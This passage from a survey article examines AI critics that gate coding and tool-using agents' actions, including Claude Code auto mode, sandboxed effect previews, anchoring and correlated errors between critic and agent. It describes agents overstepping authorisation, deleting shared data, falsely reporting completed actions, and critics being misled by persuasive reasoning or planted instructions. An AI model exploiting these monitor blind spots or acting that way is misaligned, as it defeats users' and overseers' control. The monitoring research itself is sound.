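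The same thing can happen with the agent's own probabilities. On Mind2Web, a set of recorded web tasks, Zeng and colleagues found that the agent's likelihood had an AUROC of 0.34 to 0.37 across three models, so the agents generally gave higher probabilities to their wrong actions than to their correct ones. On AMEX, a set of phone tasks, the AUROC was 0.68 to 0.75.

### Filtering calls or telling the agent its score

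Zhao and colleagues tested two ways to use the scores. In the first, a program accepts the highest-scoring calls and sends the rest to a person. Accepting only the top half raised the share of correct calls from 69.2% to 74.3% on BFCL and from 36.7% to 52.4% on xLAM. They compared this with accepting calls at random. A tougher control would have been to accept the calls in which the agent stated the most confidence.

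They also planted one wrong call in each task and allowed one review per task. On xLAM, reviewing the lowest-scoring call repaired the planted error 92% of the time, compared with 42% for a randomly chosen call. On NESTFUL, the figures were 65% and 40%. Planted errors may be easier to spot than an agent's own, because a corrupted value may not fit the rest of the call.

In the second use, the agent receives the score with the result of each call and decides for itself what to do next. The researchers tested this on NL2BASH, a set of tasks in a computer's command shell, and on a hard set of AppWorld tasks:

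| What the agent saw with each result | NL2BASH success | AppWorld success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 39.9% | 59.5% |
| A notice of an audit, but no number | 38.9% | – |
| A random number from 0 to 1 | 44.0% | 72.7% |
| P(YES) | 43.0% | – |
| Request-adjusted likelihood | 47.2% | – |
| Value likelihood | 49.7% | – |
| Combined score | 51.8% | 73.1% |

On NL2BASH, showing the combined score raised success by 11.9 percentage points: 29 of the 193 tasks went from failure to success, and 6 went from success to failure. Showing a random number raised success by 4.1 points, which is 7.8 points less and could easily be due to chance. Only the likelihood scores and the combined score did better than the random number, while $P(\text{YES})$ did not.

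On AppWorld, the critic's judgement made no detectable difference. The combined score raised success by 13.7 points, turning 100 of 417 tasks from failure to success and 43 from success to failure, but the random number raised it by 13.2. Runs with the real and random scores ended differently on 90 tasks. Of these, 46 succeeded only with the real score and 44 only with the random one.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the contrast to what the agent can already see. A failed step in AppWorld usually produces a Python error message showing what went wrong. A faulty shell command often returns a normal-looking but wrong answer, such as an incorrect file count. In a set of published NL2BASH runs, half of all wrong steps produced output with no error message, so a critic could give the agent information missing from the output. The scores shown to the agent were also less accurate on AppWorld. Averaged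 over a whole task, they predicted success with an AUROC of 0.39, compared with 0.64 on NL2BASH.

This explains why the real score didn't beat the random one on AppWorld, but not why a random number helped so much. It may have prompted the agent to check its work, though announcing an audit had no such effect on NL2BASH, and the study doesn't report that test on AppWorld. On NL2BASH, the random numbers also varied about twice as much as the real ones and sometimes fell very low. The researchers therefore don't claim that the real score's advantage came only from low numbers appearing at the right steps.

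In a related experiment, the agent reviewed its finished work with a score beside each call. The scores helped on xLAM, and they worked less well there when attached to the wrong calls. They didn't help on NESTFUL or a newer version of BFCL, where the agent could check a call by recomputing it or rereading the real result.

### Critics that estimate the chance of success

A critic can also return an explicit estimate of success, which past outcomes can help improve. Zeng and colleagues do this without training the critic. Before each action, the critic writes a probability that the action will advance the task. After the task ends, the same underlying model reads the whole record five times and labels each step as productive or not by majority vote. A store called the Critic Experience Bank keeps each step with its result, its label and the critic's original estimate. For each new action,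 the program retrieves the two most similar productive steps and the two most similar unproductive ones and adds them to the critic's prompt.

With the bank, the critic reached an AUROC of 0.635 to 0.776 across the twelve combinations of model and task set, higher than all six alternatives in every case. On Mind2Web with GPT-5.4, adding the bank raised AUROC only from 0.672 to 0.704, but cut calibration error (the average gap between the critic's estimate and the share of actions that were right) from 0.318 to 0.176. The bank therefore mainly corrected overconfidence and changed the ranking less. Only 19% of GPT-5.4's actions on Mind2Web were right by the study's strict rules, and a critic can learn from past failures to lower its estimates.

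Those rules count an action as wrong if it differs from a single recorded solution, so they also penalise reasonable alternatives. When Zeng and colleagues had a language model apply a more lenient standard, the bank still had the highest AUROC in all twelve cases.

They also used the estimates to decide which actions the agent should redo. Initially, 18.3% of actions were right. Redoing the 25% with the lowest estimates raised the share to 23.4%, compared with 19.7% for redoing a random 25% and 23.6% for choosing with full knowledge of the errors. Choosing by the agent's own likelihood lowered the share to 17.9%. The critic clearly beat the likelihood score here, although on these tasks that score tended to be higher for wrong actions than for right ones.

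Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, instead trained a 4-billion-parameter critic to predict from the record of a coding agent's work whether the work succeeded. The training data came from about 150,000 pieces of work that users had requested from OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The researchers measured success by code survival, the share of the agent's lines that remained when a project accepted the change. Only 4% of the pieces of work had this measure, so to use the rest, the researchers also trained the critic to predict 24 features that another model had labelled, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated reply from the user.

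The resulting critic predicted code survival with an AUROC of 0.69. A version trained only on benchmark tasks scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. Training a critic on what passes a benchmark's tests may therefore teach it little about which code people keep. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, the critic's AUROC was 0.62.

Even this modest accuracy helped when there were several attempts to choose from. The test used 148 SWE-bench tasks on which some of eight attempts succeeded and others failed. Choosing the attempt with the highest score solved 73.8% of these tasks, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. Choosing with the benchmark-trained critic solved only 45.6%. Accepting the first attempt that scored above 0.5 also beat a random choice, by 17.7 points, and needed an average of 1.35 attempts instead of eight. These gains apply only to tasks with mixed results,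 because the choice makes no difference when all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail.

Predicting the 24 features also made the critic more reliable across agents. When choosing among four attempts, a version trained only to predict success beat random choice by 7.0 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but did 8.1 points worse than random with Claude Opus 4.5. The version that also predicted the features beat random choice with both agents, by 3.9 points with Sonnet and 2.6 with Opus.

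OpenHands offers this critic as an experimental feature that can send the agent back to work. If a user turns this option on, the agent receives a message whenever the critic puts its chance of success below 60% or the probability of a specific problem above 75%. The message contains the predicted chance of success and any problems found, and the process repeats up to three times by default. This closely resembles the feedback in the Amazon study, so it would take a similar test with random numbers to show that the critic's judgement is what helps.

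A fixed threshold also requires the number to mean the same thing for every decision. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes evidence that an agent's confidence about whether it needs a tool can be too high while its confidence in the final answer is too low, or the reverse. The two decisions therefore need separate calibration and thresholds.

### Whether these numbers add to the agent's own

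Zhao and colleagues compared the critic's scores with the agent's stated confidence, but did not test whether the two together predict errors better than stated confidence alone. They also could not compare the critic with the agent's log-probabilities, because the commercial providers hid them. Their results show that a second model can supply a better score than the agent's stated confidence, but not how much a critic adds when the agent's log-probabilities are available.

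The gains from combining scores offer indirect evidence. The value likelihood is the same kind of quantity as the agent's log-probability, but it comes from the critic. On the parallel BFCL calls, adding the critic's $P(\text{YES})$ to this likelihood raised AUROC from 0.653 to 0.695, so a judgement can add information to a likelihood, at least when both come from the same critic.

The figures from Zeng and colleagues suggest that the critic could add little once the agent's likelihood is reversed, which turns its AUROC into 1 minus the original value. On Mind2Web, the reversed likelihood would reach 0.635 with GPT-4.1, the same as the critic with its bank of past outcomes. It would reach 0.660 with GPT-5.4, against the critic's 0.704, and 0.633 with Qwen3-Next, against 0.712. A developer would need labelled actions to know that the likelihood should be reversed. Two scores with equal AUROCs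 can also catch different errors, and the study didn't combine them.

Much of a second model's value may therefore come from its probabilities rather than its written verdict. A critic could then use less compute, since a small model can score a call in a fraction of a second without writing an explanation. But text can still help a critic arrive at its score, as with the critics that reasoned before giving a rating or read examples of past failures.

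All of these scores work best when the text the critic reads contains the evidence needed to judge an action. Zhao and colleagues limit their claims to such actions. A refund call can match the customer's request and still be wrong because the shop has already returned the money, and a shell command can look correct but fail because a file is missing. A critic that scores proposed calls also can't score a necessary call that the agent never made. Such omissions dominate in tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The researchers did not use it to test how well the critic scores individual calls because it doesn't label them as correct or incorrect.

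## What the critic is shown of the agent's reasoning and state

A critic can catch a duplicate refund only if its input shows that the shop has already paid. This might appear in an earlier tool result or in the agent's reasoning, such as "the first refund went through, but the customer is still waiting, so I'll send it again." But the agent might instead have written, wrongly, that it checked the account and found no earlier refund. The refund call would look the same, and a critic that relied on that reasoning would approve it.

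Showing the critic an agent's reasoning involves a trade-off. The reasoning can reveal a mistake that isn't visible in the action, but it is also an argument for the action, written by the model that chose it. Developers face similar choices about whether to show the critic tool results, scores and activations.

### How Claude Code's auto mode limits what the critic sees

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. By default it used to ask permission before doing so, and users approved 93% of requests. Auto mode hands these decisions to a critic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions:

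- **Tier 1** runs without review. It covers tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and actions that the user has allowed by a narrow rule.
- **Tier 2** also runs without review. It covers edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can inspect through version control.
- **Tier 3** goes to the critic. It covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

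The critic works in two stages, first giving a one-token answer, yes or no, under an instruction to lean towards blocking. The action runs unless the critic objects, in which case the same model rereads the same text and reasons in writing before it decides. The second stage can lift a block but can't add one, so it can only reduce false alarms and increase misses.

In both stages the critic sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls from the session. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages because they might persuade the critic, for instance by claiming the user had implicitly approved an action. It removes tool results mainly because they can contain instructions planted by outsiders.

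Anthropic also tried adding the agent's messages and the tool results, which lowered performance on a set of overeager actions, where the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. Showing only the tool calls gave the fewest misses, but without the user's messages the critic blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence on the verdict. It gave no figures for these comparisons. It also reported the agent's messages and the tool results together, so it's unclear which of them lowered performance.

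Hiding tool results also makes it harder for the critic to spot invented details. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the critic can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or invented it.

Anthropic measured the two stages on three sets of actions:

| | False alarms, real traffic (n = 10,000) | Misses, real overeager actions (n = 52) | Misses, synthetic data leaks (n = 1,000) |
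|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut false alarms from about 850 to about 40 in 10,000 actions. The miss rates are much less certain because they come from only 52 real overeager actions. A rate of 17% is about 9 of those actions, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The fast stage's 6.6% would be 3.4 actions, so it can't be a simple count from one run and may be an average over several. Anthropic also tuned the fast stage on this set, so its miss rate would probably be higher on new actions. The set contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out any nobody noticed.

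The same small set of actions limits the comparison of inputs, because a single action changes the miss rate by 1.9 percentage points. Anthropic may well be right to hide the agent's text, but the published evidence for doing so is thin.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the critic recognised that a command would delete something or overwrite a shared history, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not asked the agent to overwrite the history of the code. This helps to explain why the critic missed least when it was shown no user messages, since it then had nothing to mistake for consent. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by changing the prompt, but found no change that did more good than harm.

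### The critic and human reviewers on the same commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the critic with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). The reported overlap gives the full breakdown:

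| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode approved | 6 | 110 |

If either the tester or auto mode could block a command, together they would stop 943 commands (89.6%), only 0.6 percentage points more than auto mode alone. Testers blocked 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it approved, so they added little protection against the commands it missed.

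Anthropic ran this test on its own product and reported no false alarms for either side. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where mistakes had no consequences for them. Their block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which suggests that many were approving requests without careful review. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a careful expert would add.

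*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of auto mode, found that it missed far more on deliberately ambiguous tasks. Those tasks were very different from Anthropic's real traffic, and many of the actions were file edits that the critic never reviews.

### Written reasoning

Other experiments change the input only by adding an explanation. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges that read images as well as text on answers with and without a plausible explanation. Adding the explanation lowered the judges' average rejection rate by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points for wrong answers and by 10.7 to 11.6 points for right answers, depending on the type of prompt. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%.

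The explanations mainly made the judges more lenient and did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A critic that can override the agent would therefore raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors, and a developer could get the same result by raising the threshold for objecting. The change occurred mostly in open-source judges, so stronger critics may be less susceptible.

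A judge can also read reasoning without checking whether it is true. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested judges on altered worked solutions to maths problems. When only the final answer was changed, one judge accepted 18% of the solutions and another accepted 34%. When the same kind of wrong value was carried through the whole solution, acceptance rose to 25% and 54%, although more of the reasoning was wrong. Changing a number in the middle and keeping the right final answer made no measurable difference.

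An agent's mistakes are often consistent with its reasoning. Suppose an agent deletes a shared database because it believes the database is a private test copy. The deletion makes sense given that belief, so a critic that checks whether the action fits the reasoning will find nothing wrong.

Reasoning can still expose a plan that no single action reveals. Anthropic presents its action critic as a complement to a separate monitor that reads the agent's reasoning. With this separation, a developer could use the reasoning without showing its argument to the action critic. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide in frontier models, because they increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

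### Tool results and the effects of a command

There is a stronger case for showing the critic more of the record of what happened. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated a customer-support desk with a scripted agent that always follows the correct procedure. A program then inserted one fault into a correct run, such as paying a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. Four of the six fault types left the agent's final reply unchanged.

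Qwen2.5 14B judged these runs from the customer's request and the final reply alone. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in those four types, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often because the request and reply were the same in both. The proper measure is the difference between those two rates, which was zero. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

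The instructions accounted for part of this improvement. In a later set of runs, Mohammadi showed the judge every step but asked only whether the reply was good. The difference in flag rates was 0.69, compared with 1.00 when the judge had to check each step. Seeing the steps also did not make the judge check the reply. In one run, the agent falsely told the customer that it had cancelled a subscription. The judge went through all six steps and approved the run with a confidence of 0.92. Across four invented promises of this kind, it caught one wording all 8 times and the other three only once in 42 runs.

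These inserted faults favor a judge that reads every step. When Qwen2.5 14B ran the desk itself for 60 episodes, a rule checker found fault with 13, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of these, while the step-checking judge flagged only 6. But the reply-only judge also flagged 18 of the 47 episodes that passed, and the step-checking judge flagged 4. So whether a fuller record helps depends on where an agent's mistakes show up.

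Even a full record of past steps may not show what the next command will do. For example, `make clean` runs instructions stored in a project file, so it may delete temporary files in one folder and source code in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Caper, a system that runs each command before the critic judges it. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command with the network off, and records file changes, attempted connections and output. The critic reads a short report of these effects. Caper keeps the changes if the critic approves and restores the snapshot if it objects.

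Wu and colleagues tested different inputs on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that damaged a file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The first column of figures below is the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm, and the second is the share of safe twins in which the critic blocked the command:

| What the critic saw | Harm | False alarms |
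|---|---|---|
| Command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Showing the critic more of the dialogue made it stricter, which reduced harm but raised false alarms. Asking the same model to predict the effects reduced harm further, but it was still too unsure to approve the safe twins. When it was shown the observed effects, it could tell the harmful cases from their safe twins. Adding the dialogue to the observed effects seemed to increase harm, from 1 of the 102 tasks to 8. The difference is small and comes from single runs, but it is consistent with Anthropic's finding that extra context can hurt.

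The critic must also be able to use the evidence it is shown. When the critic was a weaker model, showing it the observed effects cut false alarms from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

The same researchers tested Claude Code's auto mode with GPT-5.6 Luna as the critic instead of Anthropic's model. It blocked the harmful command in 4 of the 102 dangerous tasks and the harmless one in 4 of their safe twins, so it couldn't tell them apart. When Caper replaced the built-in critic, with the same two models, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. The danger in these tasks is in places auto mode doesn't check, so they exaggerate Caper's advantage. On a broader set of 682 tasks, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

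Caper added little delay or expense. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and running the command in the sandbox added about half a second. But Caper handles only shell commands, and it can't undo anything that leaves the sandbox, such as a message to a customer.

Anthropic has since given its own critic more facts. The critic now sees the state of the code repository before a command that could discard unsaved work, and it checks whether an upload's destination is public or private. Programs supply these facts, so the critic doesn't have to read the agent's argument for the action to get them. After these and other changes, the critic's miss rate on synthetic attacks built by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, fell from 12% to 7%.

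Other developers show their critics more. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the critic for its coding agent, Codex, sees the user's messages and the agent's visible updates, tool calls and tool outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The critic can also run its own read-only checks. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, lets its critic open files in the workspace. Gomes and McPeak point out in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that nobody can judge a command that runs a script without knowing what the script contains.

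*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Codex critic approved 99.1% of real requests and denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Its 9.7% miss rate can't be fairly compared with Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic's overeager actions came from real sessions. A better test keeps the model fixed and changes its access. OpenAI did this with a GPT-5 code reviewer and found that it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run code than when it saw only the proposed change.

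### Earlier scores and verdicts

Experiments on anchoring, the tendency of a judgement to drift towards a value seen beforehand, suggest that it is risky to show the critic the agent's action score as well.

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score. The score was random and always below 4, the mark needed for acceptance. Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings in this condition, by up to 0.71 points on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted texts 22 percentage points less often, and GPT-4.1 14 points less often. The effect was weakest for code review, at 0.05 points on average. Because the prompt added several details at once, the previous score may not have caused the whole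 drop.

The researchers found a similar effect on a practical task, checking whether marketing messages followed the rules. They asked GPT-4.1 to judge 222 messages that an older classifier had labelled wrongly. It labelled 48 of them correctly when it couldn't see the old label, but only 25 when it could. They also attached wrong labels to messages that the older classifier had judged correctly. Of the 167 that GPT-4.1 got right without seeing a label, it switched to the wrong label on 17.

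Those random scores were always low, so the rating experiment could show only a downward pull. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tested both directions with worked solutions to hard physics questions. Seven models checked the solutions for errors while also being shown an answer that the prompt described as certified. They flagged solutions with wrong conclusions 66 percentage points less often when the certified answer agreed, and solutions with right conclusions 58 points more often when it disagreed. The solutions stayed the same, and all seven models shifted in the same direction.

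An action score is less authoritative than a certified answer, so it may influence the critic less. But any shift towards the score makes the critic's verdict less independent, so the verdict adds less information.

Prompting didn't reliably fix the problem. On the marketing messages, telling GPT-4.1 to ignore earlier judgements removed the average loss of accuracy. On a rating task, the same warning didn't help, and asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop from 0.43 to 0.63 points. It's safer to keep the score out of the critic's prompt so that the critic judges independently. A program can combine the score with the verdict afterwards.

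### Beliefs and activations

An agent's activations may contain information that isn't clear from its action or its reasoning. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such information in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The agent had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal on a 9-by-9 grid, which it could see in full at every step.

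The researchers trained probes to recover what the agent "believed" about its position, the key and the door. They also inferred how much the agent valued each state from the actions it chose. Together these give the belief-action gap, the value the agent gives up by not taking the best action under its own beliefs:

$$R=\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

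Here $q$ is the probability the probes assign to each state $s$, $T(s,a)$ is the state that action $a$ leads to, and $g$ is the inferred value of that state. Suppose the probes put 80% on one cell and 20% on another. Moving up would be worth 1 from the first cell and 0 from the second, or 0.8 on average. Moving left would be worth 0.2 from the first and 0.7 from the second, or 0.3 on average. If the agent moves left, the gap is 0.5.

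Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the agent had to act at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Even in the 2,465 decisions where the probes read the state correctly both times, the gap after reasoning was still 0.288. The researchers conclude that the agent often represents useful information more reliably than its behaviour reflects it.

The evidence is stronger for beliefs than for values. Before reasoning, the probes read the key and door correctly in every held-out case and placed the agent within one cell of its true position 95.5% of the time. The inferred values predicted only 45.2% of held-out actions after reasoning, with four actions to choose from. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from errors in the estimated values.

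The researchers in the study also forced the agent to answer at many points in its written reasoning, and found that its preferred action typically settled about halfway through the text. When the agent also announced a choice in words, its preference had usually settled hundreds of tokens before it did so. A critic reading the later part of the reasoning may therefore be reading a justification for a choice already made.

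The reasoning text still influenced the action. When the researchers paired one decision's prompt with reasoning from another, the agent gave the action that matched that reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the action it had originally chosen for the prompt only 0.13 to 0.17. This experiment tested an agent, but a critic built on a similar model might be just as easily influenced by the reasoning it is shown.

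Most critics can't read activations, and providers of closed models don't expose them. Asking the agent direct questions is a simpler way to learn what it believes. Okcu and colleagues asked, for example, whether the cell in a given direction was a wall. In three cases the agent correctly answered that it was and still chose to walk into it. A program could catch that contradiction without reading the agent's reasoning.

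The answers also helped predict mistakes. Okcu and colleagues took points at which the agent preferred a best move and predicted whether it would switch to a worse one within three sentences. Adding the agent's answers to a prediction based on behaviour raised the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure suited to rare events, from 0.273 to 0.334. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.014 to 0.123, and the answers came from only 46 decisions by one model in one grid. The researchers did not pass the answers to a critic, which would be an easy next experiment.

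## When the critic shares the agent's errors

A critic that only repeats the agent's judgement, including its errors, can write a long and careful analysis and still approve the actions that the agent got wrong.

A critic can share the agent's errors because the two share weights. If a model has learned the wrong name for a command's option, a second call to the same model will probably accept that name too. Models from different developers can also learn the same error, because they train on much of the same public text. A critic may rate text more highly when it resembles its own writing. Even two very different models can make the same mistake if both lack the same fact or rely on the same out-of-date records.

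*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) compares the effect of changing the model with the effect of changing the information. In its tests, which involved stale or degraded data, an action went ahead only if two model calls both approved it:

| Second call | Unsafe actions approved |
|---|---|
| Same model, same data source | 74.2% |
| Different model family, same data source | 62.9% |
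| Same model, independent data source | 33.3% |
| Different model family, independent data source | 22.9% |

Changing the critic's data source helped far more than changing its model, though the tests were built around data faults, which favours that result. When every source was degraded, a critic with both changes still let through 41.4% of the unsafe actions.

Two calls to one model can also reach different judgments, because the critic sees the action in a new context. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often leave an error alone in their own output but fix it when the prompt presents it as coming from elsewhere. The rate of this blind spot averaged 64.5% across models. A separate call that presents the action as someone else's work may therefore catch mistakes the agent would have left uncorrected, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

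### Why accuracy on errors in general can mislead

Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. A developer is choosing between two critics. Each approves 90% of right actions, and each misses 25% of the errors in a test set collected from many different models. On this agent's own errors, however, one critic still misses 25% and the other misses 75%:

| Critic's miss rate on the agent's errors | Right actions approved | Wrong actions approved | Share of approved actions that are right |
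|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 72 | 5 | 94% |
| 75% | 72 | 15 | 83% |

The general test doesn't distinguish between these two critics, but the first raises the share of correct actions by 14 percentage points and the second by 3.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call this improvement the verifier gain. It is the share of approved answers that are right, minus the share of all answers that are right. If $a$ is the share of all answers that are right, $t$ the share of right answers the critic approves and $f$ the share of wrong answers it approves, the gain works out as

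$$\text{gain}=\frac{at}{at+(1-a)f}-a=\frac{a(1-a)(t-f)}{at+(1-a)f}$$

The gain is zero when $t=f$, that is, when the critic approves wrong answers as readily as right ones. Here $f$ is the critic's miss rate on answers from the particular model it is checking.

Verifier gain estimates how much a model would improve if it kept trying until the critic approved an answer. This assumes the model will eventually find a correct answer. On a hard problem, the critic may correctly reject every attempt, leaving the model with no better answer. Lu and colleagues checked the estimate by letting 12 models try each problem up to ten times, with each model also serving as critic. The estimate predicted the real improvement better with ten attempts than with three.

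### Checking answers from the same model and from others

The New York University team tested 37 models on nine benchmarks covering logic, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, maths, common sense and specialist knowledge, all with answers that a program could check. Models judged their own solutions (the "self" setting), solutions from larger or smaller versions of themselves ("intra-family") and solutions from other model families ("cross-family"). The main comparison used the 21 models that had received post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

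Models gained the least from checking their own answers and the most from having a model from a different family check them. Models that were better at solving the problems did not gain more from self-checking. They were also more likely to approve a wrong answer when they or a model from their own family had written it.

Lu and colleagues then used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to measure how similar the models' solutions were. Across 108 cross-family pairings, critics approved more wrong answers and produced smaller gains when their own solutions resembled the solver's. Same-family critics also approved more wrong answers as similarity rose, but their gains were too small to show a clear trend.

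The strongest reasoning models, from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, gained almost nothing from self-checking. The researchers suspected that these models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama3 and Qwen2.5, which did gain something from a separate check. This fits the explanation, but a model can write "wait" without checking anything, and a comparison of four families can't show that checking while solving caused the smaller gains.

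The pattern may arise partly because a strong solver leaves fewer errors for a critic to remove. A critic that approves 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones has a verifier gain of 14 percentage points when the solver is right half the time, but only 4 points when the solver is right 90% of the time. In the self setting, a strong model checks a strong solver, whereas the cross-family average includes many weaker solvers. The larger cross-family gains of strong critics therefore don't come entirely from having a different outlook.

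This arithmetic doesn't explain why strong models approved more of their own wrong answers, since that rate counts only the errors. One possible reason is that strong models fail mainly on hard problems, where they would probably struggle to judge anyone's answers. Post-training may have had a similar effect on the Qwen3 models. After it greatly improved their problem-solving, they approved more of their own remaining errors but became better at judging answers from other model families.

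The type of task mattered too, with critics helping most in maths and logic, where checking can be much easier than solving. For example, anyone can check a completed Sudoku by looking for repeated digits. Checking a factual answer takes roughly the same knowledge as giving it, so a critic that lacks the knowledge can do little more than agree or guess. Many agent decisions, such as where to look for an apple, seem closer to the factual questions, but the study tested single answers rather than actions in a long task, so its results don't establish this. A same-model critic can still help an agent, as it did for the small agent described in the next section.

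### Whether judges favour their own answers

A strong model may approve its own mistakes because it favours its own text, or because it struggles to judge any answer to a hard question. Research on self-preference has gradually separated these explanations. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that models such as GPT-4 could often distinguish their own text from that of other models and people. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own text better, the models' preference for it also grew.

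A judge may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. To account for this, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses questions with checkable answers and looks separately at cases where the judge was wrong. A larger model would normally give fewer wrong answers, but on one set of questions Llama-3.3-70B preferred its own wrong answers 82.2% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

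Even in these cases, the judge may be failing to tell which answer is better rather than favouring its own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added the missing control in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They first had each judge compare its own wrong answer with a better one, then replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. A judge that picks the other model's wrong answer as often as its own has no preference for itself.

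On MMLU, a test of general and specialist knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 62.0%. In the control, where the wrong answers came from another model, the probability was 19.3 percentage points lower, at about 43%. Llama-3.1-8B voted for its own wrong answers with a probability of 35.5%, which differed from the control by only 0.3 points. Over 37,448 comparisons with 16 models, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. The remaining 10.4% was uneven, and larger Qwen models showed some of the clearest self-preference.

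This reduces the concern that judges favor their own answers, but it is only modestly reassuring for someone choosing a critic. In the control, Qwen2.5-72B still gave the wrong answer a 43% chance of winning when another model had written it. A critic that can't solve the problem may approve the agent's error even if the agent is a different model. Hiding the author's identity would help with the 10.4% at most.

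The newest results also show that how much a judge appears to favor its own answers depends on the measure. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a panel of models judged one another's answers to medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the rest of the panel did. Terra had the strongest tendency to score its own answers low, but still ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. Qwen 3.5 122B had the second-strongest tendency to inflate its own scores, but ranked its answers above only 30.2% of the competition because they were too weak for generous scoring to raise their rank much.

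### Different models, similar mistakes

A critic from another model family should avoid most self-preference, but it may still make the same mistakes as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured such overlap by counting how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. Unlike overall agreement, this measure doesn't rise just because both models answer many questions correctly.

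| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Suppose a critic works out its own answer and approves the agent's answer if the two match. If the critic is also wrong on half of the agent's errors, and chooses the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, it will miss 30% of the agent's errors. If it chose among the wrong options at random, it would miss 17%. That baseline is too low, however, because both people and models choose some wrong options more often than others.

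Models from the same company agreed on more errors, and so did more accurate models. On Helm, Kim and colleagues' statistical model implies that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 13.5 percentage points more often when both are wrong, while sharing a company adds only 2.2 points. On HuggingFace, the same increase in accuracy adds about 5 points, a shared company 6.6 and a shared base architecture 7.6. Using a critic from a different developer therefore gives some protection against shared errors, but less than one might expect when both models are strong.

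Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that also uses the probabilities the models give to each option:

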